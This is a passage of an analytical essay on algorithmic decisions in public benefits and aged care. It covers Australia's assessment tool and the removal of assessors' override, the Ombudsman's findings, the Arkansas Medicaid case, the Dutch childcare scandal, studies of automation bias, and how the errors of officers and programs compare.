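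The department expected staff to object. It prepared an answer to a question that began "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement" and asked how anyone would know that the algorithm was right. The answer was that the algorithm was built on data from more than 22,000 assessments, and that assessors would use their clinical judgment to complete the questionnaire.

### What the trial tested

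Assessors collected those data in 22,002 assessments during a three-month trial that began in April 2023. This was a large sample for designing a classification. The department then asked the consulting firm Taylor Fry whether the data were fit for that purpose.

Taylor Fry's opinion was mainly about a classification system that would run alongside officials' funding decisions in 2024–25 without setting the funding itself. It called such a period "prudent" before full implementation. It understood that further testing would help to settle how far a human would keep the final responsibility, but said its review did not cover whether the system would work well enough to remove that human. It also did not examine the modelling. It expected the data to be a rich source for policy work, but urged the department to validate the data further.

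The trial also collected little data on some conditions. Fewer than 3 per cent of participants, or at most about 660 people, completed the depression scale, and the same was true of each of the two incontinence scales, perhaps only because few people met the criteria for these tests. The gap in testing memory and thinking was more worrying. Assessors rarely used these tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them that the tests were important. Critics have since worried that the tool underestimates the needs of people with cognitive problems. A shortage of such people in the data could be one cause, but nobody has shown that it is.

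The Aged Care Guide, an information service for older people and their families, reports evidence given at a Senate hearing that the algorithm was never trialled before its introduction. This is compatible with the 22,002 assessments, because assessors in that trial used the questionnaire and the department used their answers to develop the classification. The trial did not test what happened when the finished algorithm set people's funding with no override, or check whether they then got the right amount of care.

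The department told the Commonwealth Ombudsman that more recent data, from more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, had informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. More assessments can show how the algorithm distributes people among the classes, but finding out whether class 4 was enough for the people in it would require following them afterwards. Open Forum notes that there are no studies of how well such assessments predict the services people later need.

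### Complaints, reviews and the Senate's bill

Older people who disagree with their class have 28 days to ask the department for an internal review. Between November 2025 and the Senate hearing, the department registered about 800 requests to review decisions by assessment organisations. It completed 181 reviews and changed the decision in 24 of them, or 13 per cent.

The Aged Care Guide published a later tally, apparently of the same kind of review. Reviewers affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132. People withdrew another 215 requests, and 102 had no legal standing. Reviewers therefore changed the decision in 24 per cent of all 541 cases, but in 59 per cent of the 224 they ruled on. The second percentage is the fairer guide to how often challenges succeeded, because it excludes requests that never got a ruling.

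Neither figure is an error rate for the tool. People with a surprising result are more likely to ask for a review, and many frail people with a wrong result probably never ask. Reviews may also miss flaws in the formula itself. A reviewer presumably has to follow the same Rules as the delegate, so she can correct a wrong answer about a person's memory but must affirm the class that follows from correct answers, even if the formula gives too little weight to memory loss.

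The other evidence consists mostly of complaints. Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, told the government about more than 150 people it said had received incorrect outcomes, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. The Older Persons Advocacy Network spoke of hundreds of complaints. Providers earn more when their clients get more funding, which is a reason for some caution about their examples, but many assessors and families have made the same complaint. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) called human oversight essential.

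On 2 July 2026, against the government's wishes, the Senate passed a bill to restore the override (The Greens, *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate*, 2026). The Greens, the Coalition (the main opposition) and Pocock sponsored it. The bill would let qualified assessors overturn a result if they believe the tool has underestimated a person's needs or priority. It would also require more transparent decision notices and allow backdated reassessments for anyone assessed since November 2025. To become law, it must also pass the House of Representatives, where the government has a majority. In October, the law still gave assessors no power to replace a result.

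As a concession before the vote, the government announced that people would be able to intervene in "outlier" cases. It had also made an exception for people with motor neurone disease, a fatal illness that gradually paralyses the body, and allowed double assessments as a temporary workaround. Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokeswoman, said these measures proved that the tool didn't work. That doesn't follow, since a tool can suit most people and fail a small group with an unusual illness. But the exceptions show that the government no longer trusts the formula to handle every case on its own.

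### The Ombudsman's findings

The Commonwealth Ombudsman published the results of a formal investigation on 26 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. Assessors could not change a result even when they thought it clinically inappropriate. The public also had no adequate explanation of how the answers produced a class.

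The Ombudsman also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the Robodebt Royal Commission. One was that agencies should give people plain-language explanations, a way to seek review, and public access to business rules and algorithms. The other was that a body should monitor and audit automated decisions.

The Ombudsman said that without more openness the tool was a "technological black box". A year earlier, an official had written in an internal email that it was "not a black box model" and that independent experts could examine it. Both may be right. Equations with fixed weights are easy to inspect for anyone who has them, but the Rules left out the third layer, so outsiders couldn't redo the calculation. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, almost a year after that email. The Ombudsman welcomed this but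 could not yet tell whether outside experts could use it to reproduce people's results.

The investigation supports conclusions about how the department ran the system. It did not test whether the tool's results were clinically correct or how often people got a wrong one, so it does not show whether the algorithm assigns worse classes than assessors did.

The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let delegates substitute another decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's best interests. Unlike the Senate's bill, the proposed law would not be limited to results that are too low. The department "noted" the recommendation and pointed to a narrower process for complex cases. A review route for exceptional circumstances is due in January 2027. The government has also promised an independent review of both algorithms, with a report in the first half of 2027.

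If the January route treats only rare diagnoses as exceptional, it won't help an ordinary 85-year-old whose several moderate problems add up to more than the formula assumes. Someone also has to notice that a case is exceptional and refer it, and assessors now have little reason to record their disagreement. Officials could not tell the Senate inquiry how often delegates had challenged the algorithm's results.

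### The Arkansas case

Arkansas made this change almost ten years before Australia, and its courts have already dealt with the consequences. Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes, pays for care workers to help disabled people in the state who would otherwise qualify for a nursing home. Before 2016, a nurse interviewed each person and used her own judgment to set their weekly hours of care. From January 2016, nurses still asked the questions, but an algorithm used about 60 of the answers to place each person in one of roughly two dozen tiers, each with a fixed number of hours.

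Some people lost much of their care. Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours of care a week to 32, although her condition had not improved. Her nurse saw this but could not change her hours. State officials defended the algorithm as more objective than the nurses had been.

Bradley Ledgerwood, who also has cerebral palsy, sued the state together with other recipients. The lawsuit revealed that the contractor's software left out diabetes and mishandled cerebral palsy. A nurse with the final say might never have discovered these faults, but she could have rejected the software's result and kept Dobbs's hours the same.

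The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the algorithm in November 2017, and trial judge Wendell Griffen blocked it permanently in May 2018. The courts ruled on procedural grounds, because the state had not properly told the public that it was replacing the nurses' judgment, so people had no real chance to comment on the change. Neither court ruled out using a formula to set a person's hours of care. The state later adopted a different method.

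Australians would find it hard to win on the same ground because their government wrote the change into an Act and published Rules. They would have a better argument about the equations the government left out of them. Litigation over disability budgets in Idaho centered on a similar question, whether people could find out how the state had calculated their amount.

The comparison also shows two different kinds of fault. The Arkansas contractor's software departed from the formula that experts had designed, and anyone with the design could in principle show this. An assessor who thinks an Australian class is too low usually thinks the formula gives the wrong weight to something, even when it works as its designers intended. Reading the code can't settle that disagreement, because it is clinical.

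### Australia's disability budgets

Australia's disability insurance scheme, the NDIS, is moving towards formulas too. Traditionally, a planner went through a disabled person's requests and decided which supports were "reasonable and necessary". Amendments in 2024 created a new kind of plan, in which an assessor reports on the person's support needs and the agency then calculates a total budget by a prescribed method. Davy reports that many people worry about "robo-planning", in which computer-guided tools generate the budgets.

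Under the 2026 NDIS bill, computers could also make decisions that require judgement. *NDIS reforms set to become law* (SBS News, 2026) reported that the Senate was likely to pass the bill in August with the Coalition's support. *Human v Algorithm. NDIS wrecking ball misses target* (Weisenberger, 2026) described the change as putting care under an algorithm's control and "stripping humans out of the process".

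This overstates what such a power does. A law that lets an agency use a computer doesn't oblige it to, and under the 2024 amendments a person still assesses the need. But the legal text offers little reassurance, because the agency could keep a planner on every budget this year and remove planners next year without going back to Parliament. Disabled people therefore have to look at how the agency uses the power and whether it promises to keep a person involved in particular decisions.

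Who applies the budget method may matter less than how much choice the method leaves. If it gives one figure for each set of assessment answers, a planner who applies it by hand has to reach the same figure as a computer. Campaigners who want a person to make the decision would then gain very little unless that person could also depart from the method. In aged care, for example, an official formally makes the decision, but the Rules forbid her to disagree with the result. The NDIS power differs in that it allows the agency to do without an official.

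### Like needs, like support

The main argument for a formula is consistency. People with similar needs should get similar support, but officers who rely on their own judgment give them different support. A formula always gives the same result for the same answers. On this view, a formula should set the amount, and nobody should change it from case to case.

Almost everyone agrees that people with similar needs should get similar support, but this principle doesn't determine how much they should get. A programme that gave everyone with advanced dementia one hour of help a week would meet this standard. People with different needs should also get different support, and a formula can fail to provide it by ignoring a difference. The IAT takes account of the help a person already has, so a woman whose daughter cooks for her may rightly get less than a neighbour who has the same illness but no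 such help. However, anything the assessor can record only in free text doesn't affect the amount of support.

MND Australia's *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026) objects that people with motor neurone disease have ended up at every funding level. On its own, this is weak evidence of inconsistency, because someone in the first months of the disease may need little help and someone in the last months may need help with everything. Stronger evidence would be two people at the same stage, with the same help at home, who were given different levels. Another limit is that a person with the disease may lose abilities within weeks, so a level that was right on the day of the interview can soon be too low.

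There is some good evidence that officers' decisions varied. Greg Pugh, who runs the department's home support division, told the Senate inquiry that people with similar clinical needs had received "vastly different outcomes" depending on where they lived and who assessed them. The previous scheme had four funding levels. In 2024–25, about 20 to 25 per cent of approvals nationally were for the highest level, but in some jurisdictions the share was as high as 60 per cent.

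Part of that gap could reflect real differences in need. People in a remote region, for example, might ask for help only when they are already very frail. But they would have to be much frailer to account for a share more than twice the national one, so assessors' habits probably also played a part. A better test would be to have two assessors evaluate the same people independently and measure how much their decisions differ.

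Pugh also pointed to A$4 billion in unspent funds that had built up under the old scheme as a sign that assessors had sometimes awarded more than people needed. This is harder to interpret. An older person may leave money unspent because she doesn't need it, because no care worker is available in her town, or because she is saving it for a bad month, and the total doesn't show how much went unspent for each reason.

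A formula treats like needs alike only if assessors describe them alike. One assessor may record that a man dresses himself, while another notices that it takes him forty minutes and records that he needs help. A phone interview may miss what a visit would have revealed. The department itself has blamed assessors' answers for wrong results, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. If that explanation is right, assessors still vary, and their differences affect the formula's results. Assessors who can't change a class also have a reason to shade their answers to get the class they think is right. This would restore their discretion in a form nobody could monitor, although it's not known how often it happens.

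Open Forum adds that each of the 11 clinical instruments has its own error rate and that these errors compound. Unrelated errors partly cancel out, however. If each of the 11 scores is typically off by one point, the sum is typically off by about 3.3 points (the square root of 11), which changes the result only for people near the boundary between two classes. But errors don't cancel if they have the same cause. A proud man who plays down every problem will get low scores on all the instruments, and a formula that only adds up his scores can't correct for that, though an experienced assessor sometimes could.

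A person can oppose the ban on changing individual results while accepting that officers' decisions vary and that a formula reduces the variation. Assessors could start from the formula's class and depart from it only with written reasons, and the department could compare how often they did so in each region. This would bring back some inconsistency, though probably much less than under the old scheme. It would also give the department a record, which it now lacks, of the cases its own experts think the algorithm gets wrong. How carefully assessors would use this power is uncertain, since people who check a computer's results don't always notice its mistakes.

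The government also hoped that the new assessment system would shorten waiting times, but the evidence is mixed. The ANAO counted about 113,150 people waiting for an assessment in October 2025, with an average wait of 53.5 days outside hospitals. By early 2026 the queue had fallen to about 103,500 people, but the median wait was 27 days, more than a fifth longer than in 2023–24. The average and median waits aren't comparable, so they don't show how waits changed after November 2025. The interview takes most of the time, and removing the override doesn't shorten the interview.

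### Need or budget

The department openly describes standard assessments as a way to share limited funding consistently and fairly. Critics often say that such a formula is presented as a measure of need but actually rations a budget. Since the department acknowledges that funding is limited, the useful question is where in the process the limit applies.

Turning a person's needs into a sum of money involves at least three choices: which facts count as need and how much weight each one gets, where to set the boundaries between classes, and how much to pay each class. Clinical evidence can guide the weights. It can also inform the boundaries, if people just above a boundary really do need more help than people just below it. The amounts are a political choice, because a government could halve all eight without changing anyone's class.

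The algorithm for priority is openly a rationing device, since people need a place in a queue only when there is too little funding for all of them. A Senate committee counted more than 200,000 older people waiting for a package or an assessment, and its report, the Australian Parliament's *Aged care service delivery*, recommended that the government work towards ending the rationing of packages. It is less clear whether the algorithm for classes is also meant to ration care. According to Taylor Fry, the department wanted the trial data for budget costings as well as for the classification, and the government removed the override during budget preparations. This suggests that cost control was one of the aims, but any government that pays for care has to estimate the cost, and the evidence doesn't show that anyone moved a boundary between classes to save money.

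The disability budgets give more reason for the same suspicion. SBS News reports that the 2026 bill largely keeps the cuts in the May budget, which forecast A$37.8 billion in savings over four years. If the agency chooses its method for setting disability budgets after the government has chosen the savings, people will struggle to believe that the method measures only need, even if its designers worked in good faith.

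Officers also ration support. Lipsky's caseworkers made people wait, or attended to some and neglected others, though few would have called this rationing. An assessor in a generous region who approved the highest level for most of her clients may have left less for people elsewhere. The advantage of a formula is that the government could publish its estimate of the care people in each class need, next to the amount it is willing to pay. Older people could then see whether they received too little support because the tool misjudged their needs or because the government had decided not to meet them in full.

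The override in the Senate's bill is open to criticism because it works in only one direction. Assessors could correct a class that is too low but would have to leave one that is too high. Even if every correction were justified, together they would raise the cost of the programme, and if the total budget stayed the same, other people would wait longer for their funding. An override that worked in both directions, as the Ombudsman's recommendation seems to allow, would cost less, but some people who asked for a second look could end up with less money than the formula had given them.

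## What a human approver adds

A human approver improves a claimant's award when she notices that the computer's result is wrong, has the power to replace it, and replaces it with a better one. An approver who never does this adds little except delay. Giving Australian aged care assessors their override back would therefore help older people only if the assessors could tell when the computer had assigned the wrong class.

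### What an approver needs

An approver needs access to the facts behind an award. If an officer's screen shows only a name, an award of £412 and buttons to approve or reject it, she has no basis for choosing. If the screen also shows last month's award, she can spot a sudden drop, and if it shows the payslips, she may find out why. But if she has only the records, she will miss any mistakes in them. For example, an officer who saw only the averaged income in a Robodebt case would have agreed with the debt.

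The approver also needs to understand the result. If a formula gives a disabled man 32 hours of care and she expected 50, she needs to know whether it left out his epilepsy or rightly allowed for his wife's help. An explanation may mislead her, though. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* reports a 2026 experiment in which 46 doctors answered questions with and without a language model's advice. Doctors who had the right answer resisted wrong advice 92 per cent of the time when it came without a supporting citation, but 35 per cent of the time when it came with one. Citations also made doctors more willing to accept good advice. An approver therefore needs a way to test an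 explanation, for example by changing one answer in the man's assessment and seeing how the hours change.

Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, cites an American state where experienced caseworkers took just under five minutes to check only the income in a food assistance case, and about seven and a half minutes for broader checks. A manager who expects thirty approvals an hour in effect accepts that most results will stand, because an officer with two minutes per case might only have time to compare one wage with one payslip. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) also notes evidence that time pressure and complex tasks may make people rely too heavily on a computer's advice.

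The power to override has to include the power to set a different result. Some officials, like the delegates in Australian aged care, can only correct the inputs. Others can reject a result but must then send the case back to the same program, which will produce the same figure from the same facts.

Finally, the approver must be able to override the program without suffering for it. Some American agencies require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for every override. This discourages careless overrides, but it also makes it easier for a tired officer to agree with the program. She may also worry about blame, because a wrong override is plainly her mistake, while she can point to the computer if she accepts a wrong result.

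Moderate weaknesses at each step combine into a large one. If an officer opens the file in 80 per cent of cases, notices half the errors in the files she opens, and is willing to override 70 per cent of the errors she notices, she corrects only 28 per cent of all errors.

### Automation bias and selective adherence

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a computer's output even when evidence shows it is wrong. It includes failing to act because the computer gave no warning. Selective adherence means following the output more readily when it fits a stereotype. For example, an officer might question a fraud flag on a retired teacher but accept the same flag on a young migrant. Selective adherence is harder for an agency to notice, because the officer overrides some results and so appears to be using her own judgment.

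Researchers in the Netherlands tested for automation bias and selective adherence using invented cases about teachers. In the first experiment, 605 people judged a teacher after seeing a prediction of the teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. They were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. A second experiment, with 904 people, had the same result. It also varied the teacher's ethnic background, and participants were readier to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human. A third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefit scandal, which may have made officials unusually alert to discrimination.

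These results are only partly reassuring. People who treat an algorithm like an expert may still defer too much to both. The participants also had no backlog of cases and no manager, and nobody lost money if they were wrong.

### Experiments with language models

Experiments with language models have used tasks closer to benefits work. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for food assistance but do not decide claims. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules. A control group of 31 worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggested answer with each question. The researchers varied the chatbot's accuracy from 53 to 100 per cent by choosing which suggestions were wrong.

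The suggestions helped on average. Caseworkers who worked alone got 49 per cent of the answers right, while those with the most accurate chatbots got 76 per cent. But wrong suggestions roughly halved accuracy on the 35 questions used to measure their effect, from 38 per cent for caseworkers working alone to about 19 per cent for those who saw a wrong suggestion. On the easy questions, accuracy fell from 75 per cent to about 30, although there were only four of these. Wrong suggestions evidently led many caseworkers to miss questions they would have got right by themselves.

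Participants also rejected good advice. Even when every suggestion was correct, they got only 65 per cent of the hard questions right. The underlying problem was that they couldn't judge the chatbot. Their estimates of its accuracy were almost unrelated to its real accuracy, and they followed a good chatbot about as often as a bad one. Better language models won't necessarily solve this, because people will still have to recognise the remaining mistakes.

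An approver who can't tell right results from wrong ones can make benefit awards less accurate. Suppose a program is right in 95 cases out of 100, and the approver overrides ten of the 100 at random. On average, she will override 9.5 right results and 0.5 wrong ones. Even if she corrects every wrong result she overrides, the number of correct awards falls from 95 to 86. An agency also can't judge human approval by how often approvers disagree with the program. An approver who changes one result in a hundred may be approving without looking, or the program may be right 99 times in a hundred.

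*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports a small trial in Colorado with eight adjudicators who decide unemployment benefit claims. When the facts of a claim were unclear, a language model drafted questions for the adjudicators to send to claimants and employers. The adjudicators used 22 per cent of the drafts unedited, discarded about 1 per cent and edited the rest. The state's quality reviewers, who didn't know who had written what, clearly preferred the edited questions to the model's own. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

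The adjudicators had some advantages over an ordinary approver. They worked on old claims with no backlog and knew that researchers were studying them. Drafting a question also gives an official something to improve, whereas an approver shown a finished figure can easily accept it.

### What officials do at work

In *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow interviewed frontline officials about the algorithmic tools they used. Most combined the tool with their own judgment, some ignored it, and few simply deferred to it. Interviews are weak evidence of this, though, because people often don't notice how much a computer's advice has changed their thinking.

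The best field evidence comes from American child protection. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) report a randomised trial of 4,681 cases in which teams of social workers decided which reported families to investigate. For randomly chosen families, the teams could consult an algorithm's score, from 1 to 20, for the predicted risk that a child would enter foster care. They looked at the score in at least 73 per cent of decisions when it was available, but did not follow it mechanically. Children whose cases came with access to the score had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families overall. The researchers also estimated that the teams did better than the algorithm would have done alone. They could not test this directly because legal and practical constraints ruled out letting the algorithm decide real cases.

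Other officials have done worse. Green cites evidence that London police officers judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they really were. American judges often departed from risk scores, but typically to detain people the algorithm had recommended releasing, and they tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

The social workers had the advantage of discussing each family in a group, understanding what went into the score, and knowing about the new allegation, while the algorithm relied on past records. An official who approves a monthly Universal Credit award has less to add. If the payroll figure is right, she usually has no relevant information that the program lacks, and she can only redo the sum. An approver can add more in care funding, where she may have seen the claimant's home.

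### The Dutch childcare benefit scandal

In the 2010s, the benefits office of the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as having misused childcare benefit. Many had to repay tens of thousands of euros, and some lost their homes. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Officials handled the cases and demanded the money, though people often describe the scandal as a failure of an algorithm. The harm had several causes, and a human approver would have affected each one differently.

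From 2013 the Dutch tax office used a machine-learning model to score childcare benefit applications for risk, and for years one of the inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials checked the applications with the highest scores without knowing why the model had picked them. The model unfairly influenced whom the office investigated, but it did not calculate anyone's debt. Some of the most notorious investigations began with staff suspicions about a childcare agency rather than from a model score, and staff pursued the parents who used the agency as a group.

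The debts were so large because of an all-or-nothing rule. Parents had to pay part of their childcare costs themselves. Suppose a mother had costs of €12,000, received €10,000 in benefit and had proof of paying only €1,500 of the remaining €2,000. A proportionate rule might have made her repay about €420, but the office demanded the whole €10,000. The Council of State, the country's highest court for such cases, accepted this reading of the law for years. In October 2019 it reversed its position and held that the law had left room for a proportionate approach.

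The staff also caused harm themselves. They stopped payments before finishing their inquiries, asked parents for evidence without saying what was missing, and treated small mistakes as signs of fraud. They also refused normal repayment plans to parents they had labelled as seriously at fault. In 2017 one of the office's lawyers advised that it had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them, but her managers did not act on the advice.

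Without the model, the office would probably have investigated different people but still demanded ruinous sums. A proportionate rule would have made the debts far smaller, even for parents whom the model had picked unfairly. Better approval might have stopped some investigations, but an official who accepted the all-or-nothing reading couldn't reduce a debt just because it was harsh. Officials also weren't told why the model had flagged someone, and their office rewarded suspicion. The scandal is strong evidence that having officials handle cases isn't enough to protect claimants, but it is weaker evidence about officials who have the facts, time and power that approval requires.

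### Green's case against required oversight

Green argues that requiring a person to oversee an algorithm can make matters worse. He surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restricted decisions made solely by computer, some required that officials keep their discretion, and others required that oversight be "meaningful". Most of the research he reviewed suggested that people can't reliably do what these policies require.

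Green also argues that promising human review can protect a harmful algorithm from criticism. When critics object that a proposed algorithm is inaccurate or unfair, the government can reply that an official will have the final say. But if the official can't catch the errors, the algorithm is as harmful as before. Austria's public employment service, for example, promoted its jobseeker algorithm as objective and precise, but called it merely a "second opinion" when people worried about it. Green thinks that if an algorithm needs frequent correction, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

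Requiring human oversight also shifts blame to the person doing the overseeing. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a clearly incorrect facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigation, although he had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, calls a person in the detective's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the person nearest an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the organisation that chose and designed it.

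A benefits clerk who approves hundreds of awards a day puts her name on each decision, but she didn't write the rules or set her workload. She may still deserve some blame if she had ten minutes to review a file and missed an obvious contradiction. But if her managers gave her only two minutes, they shouldn't be able to cite her approval as proof that someone checked the case.

Most of Green's evidence concerns predictions, especially in policing and criminal justice, so it applies less directly to a program that adds up allowances. He would let a trustworthy algorithm decide mostly or entirely by itself when the decision needs little discretion. For other decisions, he would require the agency to show in advance that using an algorithm is appropriate and that any human oversight works, and then submit its case for public review and approval.

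### Making approval stronger

The natural reply to Green is that agencies should strengthen weak approval. If officers approve wrong results because they have two minutes per case, the agency could give them ten. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists other measures. Officers can make their own judgment before they see the computer's result, and give reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing. Supervisors can audit a sample of agreements to find officers who approve without looking. An agency could also put cases with known errors into the queue and count how many its officers catch, which would measure the quality of approval much better than the override rate.

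Green accepts that such measures may help, and mentions evidence that people do better when they commit to a preliminary decision first. But he doubts the measures can solve the problem. Training reduces automation bias without removing it, and checking a program that is usually better than its overseer is harder than making the decision unaided. He also thinks agencies have conflicting aims, since they adopt algorithms for consistency and then ask officials to be flexible.

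The trial by Grimon and Mills suggests that Green was somewhat too pessimistic, because trained people with information of their own added something to an accurate algorithm. The conflict between consistency and flexibility doesn't rule out human approval, since officials can depart from a formula for stated reasons. Green's objection about legitimacy is harder to answer. Careful approvers can catch a program's mistakes, but if the policy itself is unjust or unlawful, they will apply it more accurately and make it look more respectable.

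Strong approval also takes a lot of staff time, because an officer who judges each case before seeing the computer's answer does nearly all the work the computer was supposed to save. This may be worthwhile for a care package that someone will rely on for years, but it makes little sense for a child benefit payment that depends on two dates of birth.

### Checking samples, exceptions and the program itself

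Instead of having officials approve every result, an agency can have them check a random sample, as American states must do for food assistance. Each month the states select households at random, review their files, interview the recipients and work out what each household should have received. A fairly small sample gives a good estimate of how common errors are. If 50 of 1,000 randomly chosen awards are wrong, the true rate is probably between about 3.6 and 6.4 per cent, whether the program made ten thousand awards or ten million. But checking a sample corrects only the cases in it and can easily miss rare faults. A fault that affects one claimant in 10,000 has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing among 1,000 cases.

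Another option is to check unusual or risky cases before payment. American states have a strong reason to try this with food assistance, because from October 2027 those with a payment error rate of 6 per cent or more must pay part of the benefit costs. In the state that timed its checks, officials projected that reviewing cases chosen by three simple rules would cut the error rate by about a quarter.

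Chohlas-Wood used past federal data to simulate two ways of choosing what to check. A machine-learned risk model can rank cases by how likely they are to contain an error, but the reviewer still has to find the error. A language model could instead read the file and flag a specific discrepancy, such as a wage that doesn't match the payslip, but it would miss income that the claimant never mentioned. Of the 27 jurisdictions that started at or above the 6 per cent threshold, risk ranking brought 25 below it, the flags alone brought 19, and the two together brought 26. Where risk ranking alone and the combination could both reach the target, risk ranking alone typically took about seven times as much of reviewers' time.

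These results come from a simulation whose assumptions favour the flags. Chohlas-Wood assumed that checking a flag takes five minutes and corrects a real error 80 per cent of the time, while searching one part of a case takes ten minutes and succeeds half the time. The combination remained cheaper in most jurisdictions when he varied these figures, but nobody has shown that a language model can find errors as reliably as he assumed. In these programmes, caseworkers make the first decision. An agency could use the same kind of check on a fully automated award, but the reviewer would be the first person to see the case.

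People selected for a check may wait longer for their money, and if the selection is biased, the burden falls repeatedly on the same groups, as it did in the Netherlands. A check for unusual cases can also miss a mistake in the rules that affects everyone. Reviewers can find such a mistake in a random sample if they compare each award with the law, not just with the program's instructions.

Testing before launch is the only one of these methods that can find a fault before it affects anyone. The Colorado trial shows why a test should compare staff who have the tool with staff who work without it under the same conditions. When researchers compared adjudicators in this way, the language model made no clear difference to average quality and saved an insignificant four seconds per draft. Without that comparison, the state might well have bought the tool, because all eight adjudicators found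 it useful and quality reviewers tended to prefer its questions. In 90 comparisons, they preferred the model's unedited questions 54 per cent of the time and the questions staff had originally sent only 31 per cent of the time.

A test of an automated award would need a similar comparison. The agency could run the program on a random set of old claims, have experienced officials decide the same claims without seeing its results, and investigate every difference, since some would be the officials' mistakes. It would also need to test the approval step by giving officers a realistic workload and checking whether they fixed more wrong awards than they created. The agency would have to repeat the tests whenever the law or the program changed, and somebody would need the authority to delay the launch if the results were bad.

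## Comparing the errors of officers and programs

The errors of officers and programs are hard to compare by number alone, because one mistake can cost a claimant two pounds and another a month's rent, and a program tends to repeat its mistakes on people who have something in common. Supporters of automation often argue that agencies can stop asking officers to approve benefit amounts because programs make fewer mistakes.

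### Measuring error

The simplest measure is the error rate, the share of decisions that are wrong. Another is the money an agency wrongly pays or withholds, usually given as a share of its spending. The two measures can differ a lot. DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) estimates that 37 in 100 awards of Pension Credit, a top-up for pensioners on low incomes, were wrong in 2025–26, but more than half of the overpayments were less than £10 a week. Seven in 100 State Pension awards were wrong, but the errors came to only about half a per cent of spending on the pension.

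It also matters whether errors tend to fall on the same people. An error rate of 1 per cent might mean that every claimant has a small chance of a wrong award, or that the agency always gets the award wrong for a small group. Official statistics rarely show which of these is the case.

All of these measures need a standard of correctness, normally the law. When the Universal Credit regulations required the program to count two paydays in one month, a reviewer who checked an award against them would have marked the award correct.

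### Five thousand scattered mistakes or one thousand alike

Suppose an agency decides 100,000 claims. Its officers get 5 per cent of them wrong, independently of each other, so they make 5,000 mistakes spread across every kind of claimant. A program gets 1 per cent wrong, but its 1,000 mistakes all come from one fault, which makes it underpay all 1,000 households in which a grandparent is raising a grandchild. Their risk of a wrong award rises from 5 to 100 per cent, while everyone else's falls from 5 per cent to zero.

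Some people would prefer the officers here, because all claimants share the risk of scattered mistakes, while the program's mistakes all fall on one group. But officers would also make mistakes in about 4,950 other households, and scattering the mistakes doesn't reduce what each of those families loses.

The comparison also depends on how large each mistake is and how long it lasts. The amounts in this table are invented.

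| | Households with a wrong award | Average error per month | Months until corrected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officers | 5,000 | £30 | 12 | £1.8 million |
| Program, small fault found early | 1,000 | £30 | 3 | £90,000 |
| Program, large fault found late | 1,000 | £150 | 24 | £3.6 million |

With the same error rate, the program does either a twentieth of the officers' damage or twice as much.

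How soon the agency finds a fault depends partly on how it handles complaints. Suppose that each month 2 per cent of the households that still have a wrong award challenge it successfully, and the agency corrects only those awards. After a year, about 3,920 of the officers' mistakes and 785 of the program's would remain. However, 20 grandparents would complain in the first month, and an employee who read their letters together would probably see the pattern. The agency could then correct the other 980 awards at once. The 100 complaints about officers' mistakes that month would show no such pattern.

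A program's errors also usually take less time to correct. To find all the officers' mistakes, the agency would have to reopen 100,000 files, which would take nearly 17,000 hours at ten minutes each. It could review the 1,000 grandparents' files in under 170 hours, plus the time to fix the code, but only if its records show which claimants are raising a grandchild.

The example unrealistically favours the officers, because real officers don't err independently. They learn from the same manuals, follow the same instructions, and may share the same prejudices. The Dutch officials who pursued whole groups of parents over childcare benefit made mistakes as concentrated as a program's.

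### What official statistics count

A specialist team produces the British figures by checking a sample of claims and sorting the errors by who caused them. Fraud and claimant error both involve wrong or missing information from the claimant, but fraud also requires at least a suspicion of intent. Official error means the DWP, a local authority or the tax office caused the wrong payment by failing to act, acting late or assessing the claim wrongly, and nobody outside those bodies contributed materially. The National Audit Office's *DWP Report on Accounts 2025-26* (2026) gives £1.1 billion in overpayments and £1.2 billion in underpayments from official error.

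These categories don't separate officers' mistakes from programs' mistakes. A clerk who mistypes a rent and a programmer who leaves out a disability premium both cause official error. The department uses the categories for its accounts and to reduce losses, and for those purposes it matters more whether the claimant or the state was at fault. Officers' and programs' mistakes would also be hard to separate, because a program often calculates an award from facts that an officer entered. The same system calculates Universal Credit for everyone, so there are no hand-calculated awards to compare it with.

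A comparison between benefits is tempting, since some rely more on human judgment than others. The DWP's figures for 2025–26 include these:

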